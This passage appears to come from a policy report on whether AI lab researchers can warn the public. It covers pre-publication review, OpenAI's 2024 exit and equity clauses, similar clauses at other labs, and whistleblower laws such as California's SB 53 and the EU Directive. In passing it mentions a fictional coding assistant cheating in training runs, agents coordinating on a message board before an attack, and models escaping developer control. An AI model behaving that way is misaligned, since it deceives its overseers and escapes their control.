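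Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a finished paper on the risks of large language models. Her manager had approved the paper before more senior people stopped it. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that she had resigned, while she said the company had dismissed her. According to AIWI, some 7,000 people signed a letter in protest, Congress made inquiries and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics. The company's actions drew far more attention to the paper than it would otherwise have received.

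Companies have three main reasons for reviewing research before publication. The first is trade secrets, since a paper on why a model cheats may reveal how the company trained it. A delay often solves this, because a training method loses much of its value to rivals within a year. Misuse is a stronger reason. If a researcher finds wording that gets round a model's filters, publishing it at once would help the people the filters are meant to stop. Computer security researchers have long handled similar problems by telling the maker first, allowing a fixed time for repairs and then publishing.

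The third reason is legal exposure, which is the most troublesome for safety research. If a company publishes evidence that its model harms people, anyone who later sues can show that the company knew about the harm. Lawyers can legitimately correct a sentence that claims more than the data support, or remove a customer's private details. But the stronger the evidence of danger, the more a cautious lawyer will want to remove it, so legal risk alone should never be enough to block a finding.

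A fair review before publication would use a short public list of grounds for objecting and have a deadline of perhaps thirty days. Someone who does not manage the product would decide and give the author written reasons. If the company removed a passage, the author could say so in the published paper. Anthropic already allows METR's embedded evaluators something close to this, but it doesn't appear to have promised its own researchers the same.

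### Speaking without permission

Researchers who cannot publish sometimes talk to reporters, but anonymity gives them limited protection. AIWI cites a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, emails and documents. They gave it news stories containing leaked information, and it helped them work out which employees had seen that information. A company may legitimately search for someone who is selling its secrets, but the same search would also find a researcher who had told a newspaper about a danger. Employees who know of the tool may also hesitate to trust the company's anonymous hotline.

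Employees can voice opinions more easily than they can disclose evidence. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs at Anthropic, and neither had to reveal a test result. Voicing an opinion through an open letter is safer still, because a company can hardly dismiss hundreds of people for signing it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for freedom to go public if no such process existed. Neel Nanda, who then worked at Google DeepMind, signed by name, but several signatories from OpenAI remained anonymous.

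Two years later, more employees spoke out. More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter on slowing the automation of AI research, and a count published that September was above 1,300. The number of signatories made the worry harder to dismiss as the view of a few disaffected former employees. Readers could not learn from the letter how close any one company was to losing control of its systems, because the signatories' evidence was still confidential. The letter may have influenced Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who both endorsed a slower pace that September, but the Hugging Face attack had given them another reason.

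## Exit agreements, equity and silence

Before May 2024, resigning from OpenAI could make it harder for researchers to speak freely, because departing employees risked losing most of what they had earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Resigning should make it easier, since former employees, unlike current employees who sign an open letter, no longer have a job to lose.

### What leavers had to sign

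OpenAI was a private company that paid its staff largely in equity units that vested in stages. Start-up employees generally think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. Under OpenAI's equity documents, anyone who left had to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. Many employers ask for one, usually in return for severance pay.

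The release OpenAI gave departing employees went much further. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that it imposed a lifelong ban on criticising the company, and that even admitting the release existed would breach it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post by critics of the agreements, quotes the main clauses. These covered "disparaging" and "derogatory" remarks as well as libellous ones, so a true statement could be a breach, and they made the signatory liable for all damages OpenAI might suffer.

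In return, leavers kept equity they had already earned. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and a lawyer could have argued that OpenAI was giving nothing new. But leavers had little time to find a lawyer. Documents that Vox published on 22 May 2024 show that in two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI repeated the deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, the company replied that not signing could affect their equity and that it was "just doing things by the book". By comparison, American law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up a claim of age discrimination.

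One former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that people who did not sign could not take part in future share sales. OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock market, so staff could normally sell them only in tender offers, where the company arranges for chosen investors to buy. Someone excluded from every tender offer might hold units worth millions of dollars on paper but be unable to sell them, while OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken them away.

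The founding documents of the holding company that managed the equity also let OpenAI decide who could take part in a tender and reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. The power to cancel vested equity affected even employees who had no plans to leave, because if they angered the company enough to be fired, they could lose past earnings as well as their jobs.

### Criticism and trade secrets

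Non-disparagement clauses are easy to confuse with confidentiality clauses, which nearly every technology company uses, mostly to protect trade secrets. The table lists four statements that Ruth, the fictional tester of the coding assistant, might make after she leaves, and shows which kind of clause would prohibit each one.

| What Ruth says in public | Breaks confidentiality? | Breaks non-disparagement? |
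|---|---|---|
| "The assistant cheated in forty runs that I saw in the training logs" | Yes | Yes |
| "I no longer trust the company to launch models carefully" | No | Yes |
| "The published safety report leaves out a test the company had promised" | No | Yes |
| "The new training method works brilliantly, and this is how it's done" | Yes | No |

Beth Barnes, who signed the release when she left OpenAI and later founded METR, thinks confidentiality matters more than non-disparagement. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she pointed out that confidentiality already covers anything a researcher saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause affects only criticism based on public information. She also attributed researchers' silence to their wish to remain neutral experts and to the companies' informal power, such as being less keen to collaborate with a critic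 or making life harder for the critic's friends.

She is right about evidence, but a general judgement like Ruth's second statement can be the most useful thing a former insider says, and only a non-disparagement clause forbids it, because it reveals no secrets.

### The reversal of May 2024

Piper's report appeared on 17 May, three days after Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson said only that OpenAI's statement "reflects reality".

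Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, that the exit papers should never have mentioned the possibility, and that he had not known they did. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents Vox published four days later cast doubt on both men's accounts. Altman had signed the holding company's papers on 10 April 2023, and Kwon had signed a letter telling leavers to sign the release within 60 days or lose their units. Gizmodo took the signatures to suggest that Altman did know, but they don't prove it, because chief executives sign long legal documents they have not read closely. Kwon's account is harder to accept, because his letter stated the condition plainly. Nobody has produced evidence against the claim that OpenAI never cancelled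 any equity.

On 23 May, in a memo seen by CNBC, OpenAI told former employees, including those who had never signed, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units. It also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI did not say how many people remained under mutual agreements. Those people probably include some of the most senior leavers, who had the most power to negotiate.

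Some of the individual emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention that could change, while others released the person outright. Barnes noted that her agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so she was unsure of the email's legal status. OpenAI released another former employee from the ban on criticism, but he realised that he was still forbidden to mention that the ban had existed. He asked for permission to talk about it, and OpenAI agreed.

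### A threat that OpenAI never carried out

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, had refused to sign. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, which he estimated was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be free to say it. Even without signing, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. The May memo covered people who had not signed, so he should have kept his units, but in April he had every reason to think he was giving them up.

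Most people in his position would sign. Suppose a departing employee with $2 million of vested equity thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the company would cancel it over a critical article. The expected loss is still $100,000, and the employee gains little by publishing, because a warning mainly benefits other people. A company whose threat works this well never has to carry it out, so OpenAI's clean record could mean either that the threat silenced nearly everybody or that OpenAI never meant it.

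The ban on mentioning the agreement misled outsiders about what a leaver's silence meant. Suppose 40 per cent of leavers have a serious criticism of their company. If half of these critics normally speak up, the chance that a silent leaver is a critic is 25 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.8), so silence is mildly reassuring. If a secret clause leaves only one critic in twenty willing to speak, the chance is 39 per cent (0.38 ÷ 0.98), and outsiders can infer almost nothing from silence. Those who didn't know about the clause would have kept using the 25 per cent figure.

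The number of people the clause silenced is uncertain. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but its list came from public information, and several people wrote in to say they had not signed. Barnes said that losing money had never influenced her. She had assumed the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she took more notice of it because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. If others felt the same, the clause would have restrained conscientious people even when they doubted that OpenAI could enforce it.

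### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

Eleven of the thirteen people behind the "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks companies to commit to four principles:

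1. They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. They should provide an anonymous channel for such concerns.
3. They should let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

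The first principle covers exclusion from share sales as well as cancellation of equity. Companies have the most reason to resist the fourth principle, because an employee could decide too quickly that the other channels had failed. But companies can limit that risk by following the second, since people with a working channel would seldom need to publish secrets.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. No frontier developer appears to have adopted all four principles.

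Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories had made only one specific charge, Kokotajlo's claim that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. It suggested that the agreements they had signed might explain why they said so little. Microsoft first denied the charge but soon acknowledged that it had run early tests in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

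In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for doing so. They asked the SEC to inspect every such agreement and fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. The SEC does not normally say whether it is investigating a complaint.

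This was a more serious allegation than the ban on public criticism, because a regulator can keep information confidential and has the power to act on it. In August, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), cited the exit clauses in a letter to Altman. They questioned whether the federal government needed to step in, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

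Anthropic also used such clauses. In July 2024, a user of the LessWrong forum claimed that the company had secret non-disparagement agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied there that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some non-US employment contracts, but had been removing them since June. He said the company would not enforce old clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had not made clear that people could disclose the terms. He also said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. If so, departing employees who refused to sign risked losing only the severance pay on offer, far less than those at OpenAI did.

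### The dispute at Google DeepMind

The newest dispute concerns terms that employees sign on joining. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported on 21 October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had resigned over the company's military contracts. She told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. It made no exception for legally protected disclosures. He had formally complained about it in September, but nothing had changed.

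Current staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, dozens of them discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said contracts for new hires no longer contained the part that applies after employment. Existing contracts did not change. Employees told the Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

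Google has kept the clause but says it has no plans to use it against leavers, which is the same kind of assurance that some of OpenAI's leavers received in 2024. British law already overrides such a clause where it would stop a protected disclosure, but one employee thought an unenforceable clause could serve only to intimidate people. That may be unfair to whoever drafted it, since companies copy old contracts without much thought. But Google now knows that the clause worries its researchers, and if it doesn't plan to use the clause, it has little reason to keep it.

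Companies sometimes enforce non-disparagement terms. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting her memoir criticising the company, because her 2017 severance agreement forbade disparagement. She was not a safety researcher, but the order could discourage safety researchers who have signed similar agreements from speaking out.

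| Developer | Last known position on non-disparagement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped from standard exit papers in May 2024; most former staff released | How many people have mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | Began removing it from standard agreements in June 2024 | Whether people who signed earlier can criticise the company on subjects other than safety |
| Google DeepMind | Contracts for new British hires restrict criticism only during employment | Whether Google will amend existing contracts |
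| Meta | Enforced a 2017 severance agreement in 2025 | Its current terms, which it does not appear to have published |
| xAI | No published terms, as far as is known | Its current terms |

### Who may sell, and when

OpenAI kept its control over share sales for about a month after the exit clause ended. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars in shares* (2024) reports that in at least two early tenders, former employees could sell up to $2 million each and current staff up to $10 million. Former employees usually had to wait months longer to sell, and those who had joined competitors had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI reasonably explained that it used these deals because it had to give every seller in a tender the same financial information and did not want competitors to see it.

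Another clause let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" at any time. This alarmed people who had reported a fair market value of zero to the tax authorities when they received their units. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at that price.

By late June 2024 OpenAI had promised to stop enforcing the buy-back clause, to give current and former staff the same sales limit, and to admit people who worked for competitors to its share sales, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It kept one preference for current employees, who would sell first if investors did not want all the shares on offer.

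That preference could still be expensive. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) described a sale that December in which SoftBank, a Japanese investor, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of the $2 billion of stock that people were eligible to sell. Current staff could sell up to $10 million each, but OpenAI guaranteed former staff only $2 million, so former staff would bear any shortfall. The rule did not depend on what anyone had said about the company, but a researcher who needed cash would have done better to stay until after the sale.

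Larger sales have since reduced the problem. In 2025, OpenAI planned to let current and former employees sell about $6 billion in stock (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). *OpenAI tender offer explained*, a page by Allocations, a firm that serves private investors, cites press reports that more than 600 people sold shares that October, with a limit of $30 million each. The page also says OpenAI reportedly filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares on a stock exchange. Once the shares trade publicly and any initial ban on sales by insiders ends, people who leave OpenAI can sell without the company's help, as people who leave Google already can.

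### What equity does without any clause

Unvested equity makes people reluctant to leave even if they never sign anything. Suppose Ruth joins with a grant of $4 million that vests evenly over four years, and the company's value triples in her first year. If she resigns at the end of that year, she gives up unvested equity worth $9 million, or $250,000 for each remaining month of vesting. If she thinks a blunt memorandum carries a 20 per cent risk of dismissal, writing it has an expected cost of $1.8 million.

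A rival developer might replace much of that equity to recruit her, but a university or a non-profit evaluator could not. Unvested equity therefore discourages safety researchers more from becoming independent critics than from joining a competitor. Leaving also costs researchers the most at companies whose value is growing fastest, where an independent warning may be needed most.

New employees can be especially vulnerable if they must work for a minimum period before any equity vests. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had abolished this period for new staff, partly so that they could take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received their first equity. Anthropic still had one in 2026, and Jacob Coxon resigned before his ended. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation.

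Researchers who leave with vested shares keep a financial interest in the company they may want to criticise. For most, this is a weak reason to stay silent. If Ruth has $2 million in shares and her warning lowers the company's value by 1 per cent, she loses $20,000. OpenAI's old terms would have put the whole $2 million at risk. But a warning that halved the company's value just before she could sell would cost her $1 million.

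Owning shares also affects whether others believe a critic. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, publicly advised his former colleagues to sell their shares because he thought AI companies were overvalued. In *‘I’m just stuck’*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Ho had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he could not sell until after a stock market listing. Ho was arguing against his own interest, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said, although his new company hoped to sell data to the same companies. A critic who holds shares in a rival deserves more suspicion. Critics should disclose any shares they hold in the company they criticise or in its rivals.

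Getting rid of the conflict can be difficult. OpenAI did not let Barnes donate her equity or give it to a colleague, so in 2021 she made a binding pledge to give away 80 per cent of it. She sold all of it in 2023 because of her work at METR, and would have sold it sooner if she had had more opportunities.

### Terms that would let people speak

A company could remove most of this pressure and still protect its legitimate interests.

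| Term | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism, and a signed release for everyone who accepted one, including from any duty to keep it secret | Protect trade secrets, customers' data and details that would help an attacker; sue over damaging falsehoods |
| Vested equity with no conditions attached | Recover equity that someone obtained by fraud, through a court |
| The same proportional cut for every seller when a share sale is too small | Limit the size of a sale and keep commercial plans from people who work for rivals |
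| Sixty days to consider any exit document, and money for an independent lawyer | Offer new money in return for a release of ordinary employment claims |
| A further year of vesting for anyone dismissed within a year of a formal safety objection | Refuse it if an independent panel finds misconduct or poor work |

The last term is the most open to abuse, because an employee who expects dismissal might file an objection to protect their equity. The panel should therefore check whether complaints about the employee's work came before the objection. Resigning would still be costly, but employees could object without risking so much.

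A general ban on mutual agreements to stay silent would hurt someone who settles a harassment claim and wants neither side to discuss it. Such an agreement can cover the personal dispute and state that both sides remain free to discuss the safety of the company's models.

Former employees also need a way to show that they are free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* borrowed an idea from internet companies that publish a notice saying they have never received a secret demand for customers' data. If they later receive one, they remove the notice, and readers can infer what happened. The post invited former OpenAI staff who were free of the non-disparagement agreement to say so on a public list, which would make the silence of those still bound by it more noticeable.

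By early June 2024, only five people had publicly reported a release. Others may not have seen the list or wanted the attention, so a missing name was weak evidence. One reader noted that a private contract, unlike an American government order, might be able to require someone to make a false statement. A court might well refuse to enforce such a term, but a cautious former employee would not want to test it in court.

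A letter from the company would be better proof. On a researcher's last day, the company would sign a one-page letter stating that no agreement stops them from criticising it, listing their remaining confidentiality duties, and allowing them to publish the letter. If the company later sued over a critical article, the researcher could show the letter to the court. Every departing employee should receive one automatically, because asking for it would reveal that a researcher intends to speak.

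## Whistleblower law and its gaps

A letter that frees a former employee to criticise the company does not help a researcher who still works there and wants to report a danger, but whistleblower statutes can. They forbid employers to retaliate for certain reports, called protected disclosures. However, each statute sets several conditions, and a researcher who fails to meet one may have no protection.

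### How a whistleblower statute works

Suppose Ruth loses her job after reporting that the coding assistant cheats. To win a case against the company, she needs a statute that covers people in her position, since many protect employees but not contractors. Her report has to concern a subject the statute covers, usually a breach of the law. She normally needs to have had good grounds for believing what she reported, even if it turns out to be wrong. She must also have told someone the statute allows her to tell, typically a manager or a public authority.

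The company must also have done something that counts as retaliation, such as dismissing, demoting or threatening Ruth. The hardest part is often proving why the company acted, because it will almost always give another reason. Many statutes therefore divide the burden of proof. Ruth has to show that her report was probably one of the causes of her dismissal, and the company then has to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. If it can't, a court can order remedies such as reinstatement and back pay.

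No US federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law and AI, describes a patchwork of federal laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, along with state laws and rules that courts have developed. The most important of these for AI companies is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within their company.

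A company can also sue an employee who reveals its trade secrets. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has shielded people who pass a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

### Dangers that break no law

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, launches the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a law that the company had broken. But an employee has to decide whether to report the danger before any disaster, when it is doubtful that the company has broken a law and therefore that section 1102.5 applies.

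This gap matters less in older industries. Legislators have had decades to write rules for banks and food factories, so most serious misconduct there breaks at least one rule. AI developers create new dangers faster than legislators can write rules, so often no rule covers a danger when an employee first notices it.

Some states protect reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. According to LawAI, Illinois covers any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. New York has a similar rule, which also covers contractors. But most frontier developers are headquartered in California, so few of their safety researchers could rely on either law.

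### Three laws compared

California wrote a law specifically for AI companies, the European Union extended its general whistleblower law to cover AI, and members of the US Congress have proposed a federal statute. The table compares the main terms of the three measures.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
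| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, subcontractors' staff, board members, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What may they report? | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats its purpose | A violation of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness |
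| How sure must they be? | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable grounds to believe it is true and within the Directive's scope | Reasonable belief |
| Whom may they tell? | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority, and sometimes the public | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
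| What may the employer not do? | Retaliate, or use a contract or policy to prevent a report | Cause any unjustified harm at work, with 15 listed examples | Dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate |
| Who must prove what? | The employee shows that the report contributed; the company needs clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason | The employee shows a report and some harm; the company must justify its action | The employee shows that the report contributed; the burden then shifts to the company |
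| What can they win? | Damages, lawyers' fees and an order protecting them during the case | Full compensation and interim relief, under national law | The job back, double back pay with interest, and damages |

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list has probably grown since, because newer models generally use more computing power.

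Any employee of these companies can report a violation of SB 53 under the older section 1102.5. Only "covered employees" also have protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Ruth very likely qualifies. LawAI points out that the definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who builds the product and notices the same danger therefore can't be sure of protection.

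The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

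LawAI objects to nearly every part of this definition. Researchers can rarely calculate how many people a new danger might hurt, and New York protects reports of serious harm to even one person. A model that killed hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify, and one that helped a human criminal carry out a cyberattack of any size would not. The damage in Bullock and Arnold's example is far below $1 billion, so an employee might be better protected for reporting the company's false statements than for reporting the danger.

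The threshold would also have been a problem for anyone at OpenAI who wanted to warn the state in June 2026 about the message board the company's agents were using. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a researcher who had seen only the board would have struggled to predict 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

SB 53 protects covered employees only when they disclose information to certain people, who do not include journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but the company disputes this. Even if a court believed him, SB 53 would probably not protect what he told METR, though it could protect the same information if he had also given it to his manager.

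SB 53 also requires each large frontier developer to run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously, whereas voluntary channels can disappear when leadership changes. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This is an improvement for researchers whose findings would otherwise reach the board only in a manager's summary.

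California's SB 53 does not require an independent person to run a company's reporting channel, so the company can give the job to its own lawyers. It also does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a few people had seen the evidence. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

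The court procedure favours employees more. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence, and cannot suspend the order during an appeal. However, the fine for retaliation is small. LawAI puts it at no more than $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat to the company.

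### Article 87 and the Whistleblower Directive

The EU's AI Act contains almost no whistleblower rules of its own. Its Article 87 applies the EU's existing Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act (text reproduced in *Article 87*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection did not apply automatically until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, began enforcing the Act on the same date (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

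The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) gives employees an important advantage that SB 53 does not. An employee has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the company retaliated unless it can justify what it did. Under this rule, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have had to justify the lower ratings that several staff received after they refused to endorse documents.

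The Directive also forbids many quieter reprisals, such as a poor reference, a transfer, a refusal of training or a referral to a psychiatrist. It protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work, too. LawAI thinks this matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, but SB 53 has no such rule.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. Employees may go straight to a public authority instead. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer write to the AI Office and answer its follow-up questions without giving their names.

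An EU directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so in practice an employee relies on the French, German or Irish version. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries needed to improve their laws. They also explain that the Directive protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship. A researcher in San Francisco on a Californian contract can write to the AI Office, but the Directive won't protect her job if she does, and SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the authorities she may tell.

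Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU too. British law has long protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken, but the conditions for protection are much stricter when they tell a journalist.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill, H.R.3460, in the House. A year later, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 still listed referral to a committee as the Senate bill's last action, and in July 2026 campaigners were still proposing amendments. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

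The bill would cover any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would also cover security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo on OpenAI's security is close to what the sponsors had in mind.

The main difficulty is that the company must also have failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that Congress should remove this condition. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the company could cite even a feeble response in its defence. Courts might need years to settle what "appropriately" means. AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, but its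 objection is sound because an employee often can't see what senior managers have done about a problem, and might have to wait for them to fail before reporting it safely.

### The skipped test

Suppose Ruth learns that her company let its engineers start using a new model without first testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. No statute required that test. Her only proof is a confidential internal schedule that marks the test as "deferred".

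In California, Ruth's position depends heavily on the company's published safety framework, because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promised the test before internal use, the company broke the law by skipping it, even though no statute mentions the test. Ruth can then report the violation to her manager or the Attorney General. She can also give the schedule to the Attorney General in confidence, because federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets this way to report a suspected violation of law.

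If the company did not promise the test in its framework, Ruth needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger. The skipped test is not enough by itself, because it shows only that nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Her case would be fairly good if the previous model had nearly reached the company's danger threshold, but poor if it had come nowhere near. SB 53 still bars the company from using a contract to prevent a qualifying report. But federal protection for people who disclose trade secrets may not cover her, since she does not suspect a violation of law. She would need a lawyer's advice before handing over the schedule.

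Companies have a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because a vague framework leaves employees with fewer violations to report. SB 53 reduces this incentive a little by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days.

Now suppose Ruth works in Paris on a French contract. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks. Ruth could argue that skipping the test broke that general duty or defeated its purpose. The company would reply that the duty did not yet apply, because only its own staff used the model. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from internal use.

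The company might also claim that the model was for research. The amended text of the AI Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) excludes models that exist solely for scientific research and development. A model that writes the company's commercial software would probably not fit that description.

To be protected, Ruth needs reasonable grounds to believe that her report falls within the Directive. She does not have to win this legal argument, which helps when the law is unclear. If she has those grounds, she can tell her manager, a national authority or the AI Office, and can reveal trade secrets if she reasonably believes that this is necessary to expose the breach.

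She could also tell a journalist in some circumstances, such as when she has already reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Another is when she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. A biological weapon would do irreversible damage, but a missing test is weak evidence that the danger is imminent. Waiting for the authority would usually be safer for her, but by then the engineers would have used the model for months.

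Under the federal bill, Ruth would have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The broken promise in the safety framework would not be enough by itself, because the bill covers violations of federal law and only California's law makes that promise binding.

| Law | Report to a manager or regulator | Report to a journalist | If Ruth is a contractor |
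|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected if the framework promised the test or she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| EU Directive | Protected if she has reasonable grounds to think the company breached EU law or defeated its purpose; unclear for internal use | Protected only under the Directive's conditions for going public | The same protection as an employee |
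| US bill, if enacted | Protected if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Not protected | The same protection if she contracts directly with the developer |

Contractors often test models for dangerous capabilities, so the last column is very important. In California, a contractor who had long worked full-time for one company might persuade a court that she was really an employee, but she couldn't rely on that.

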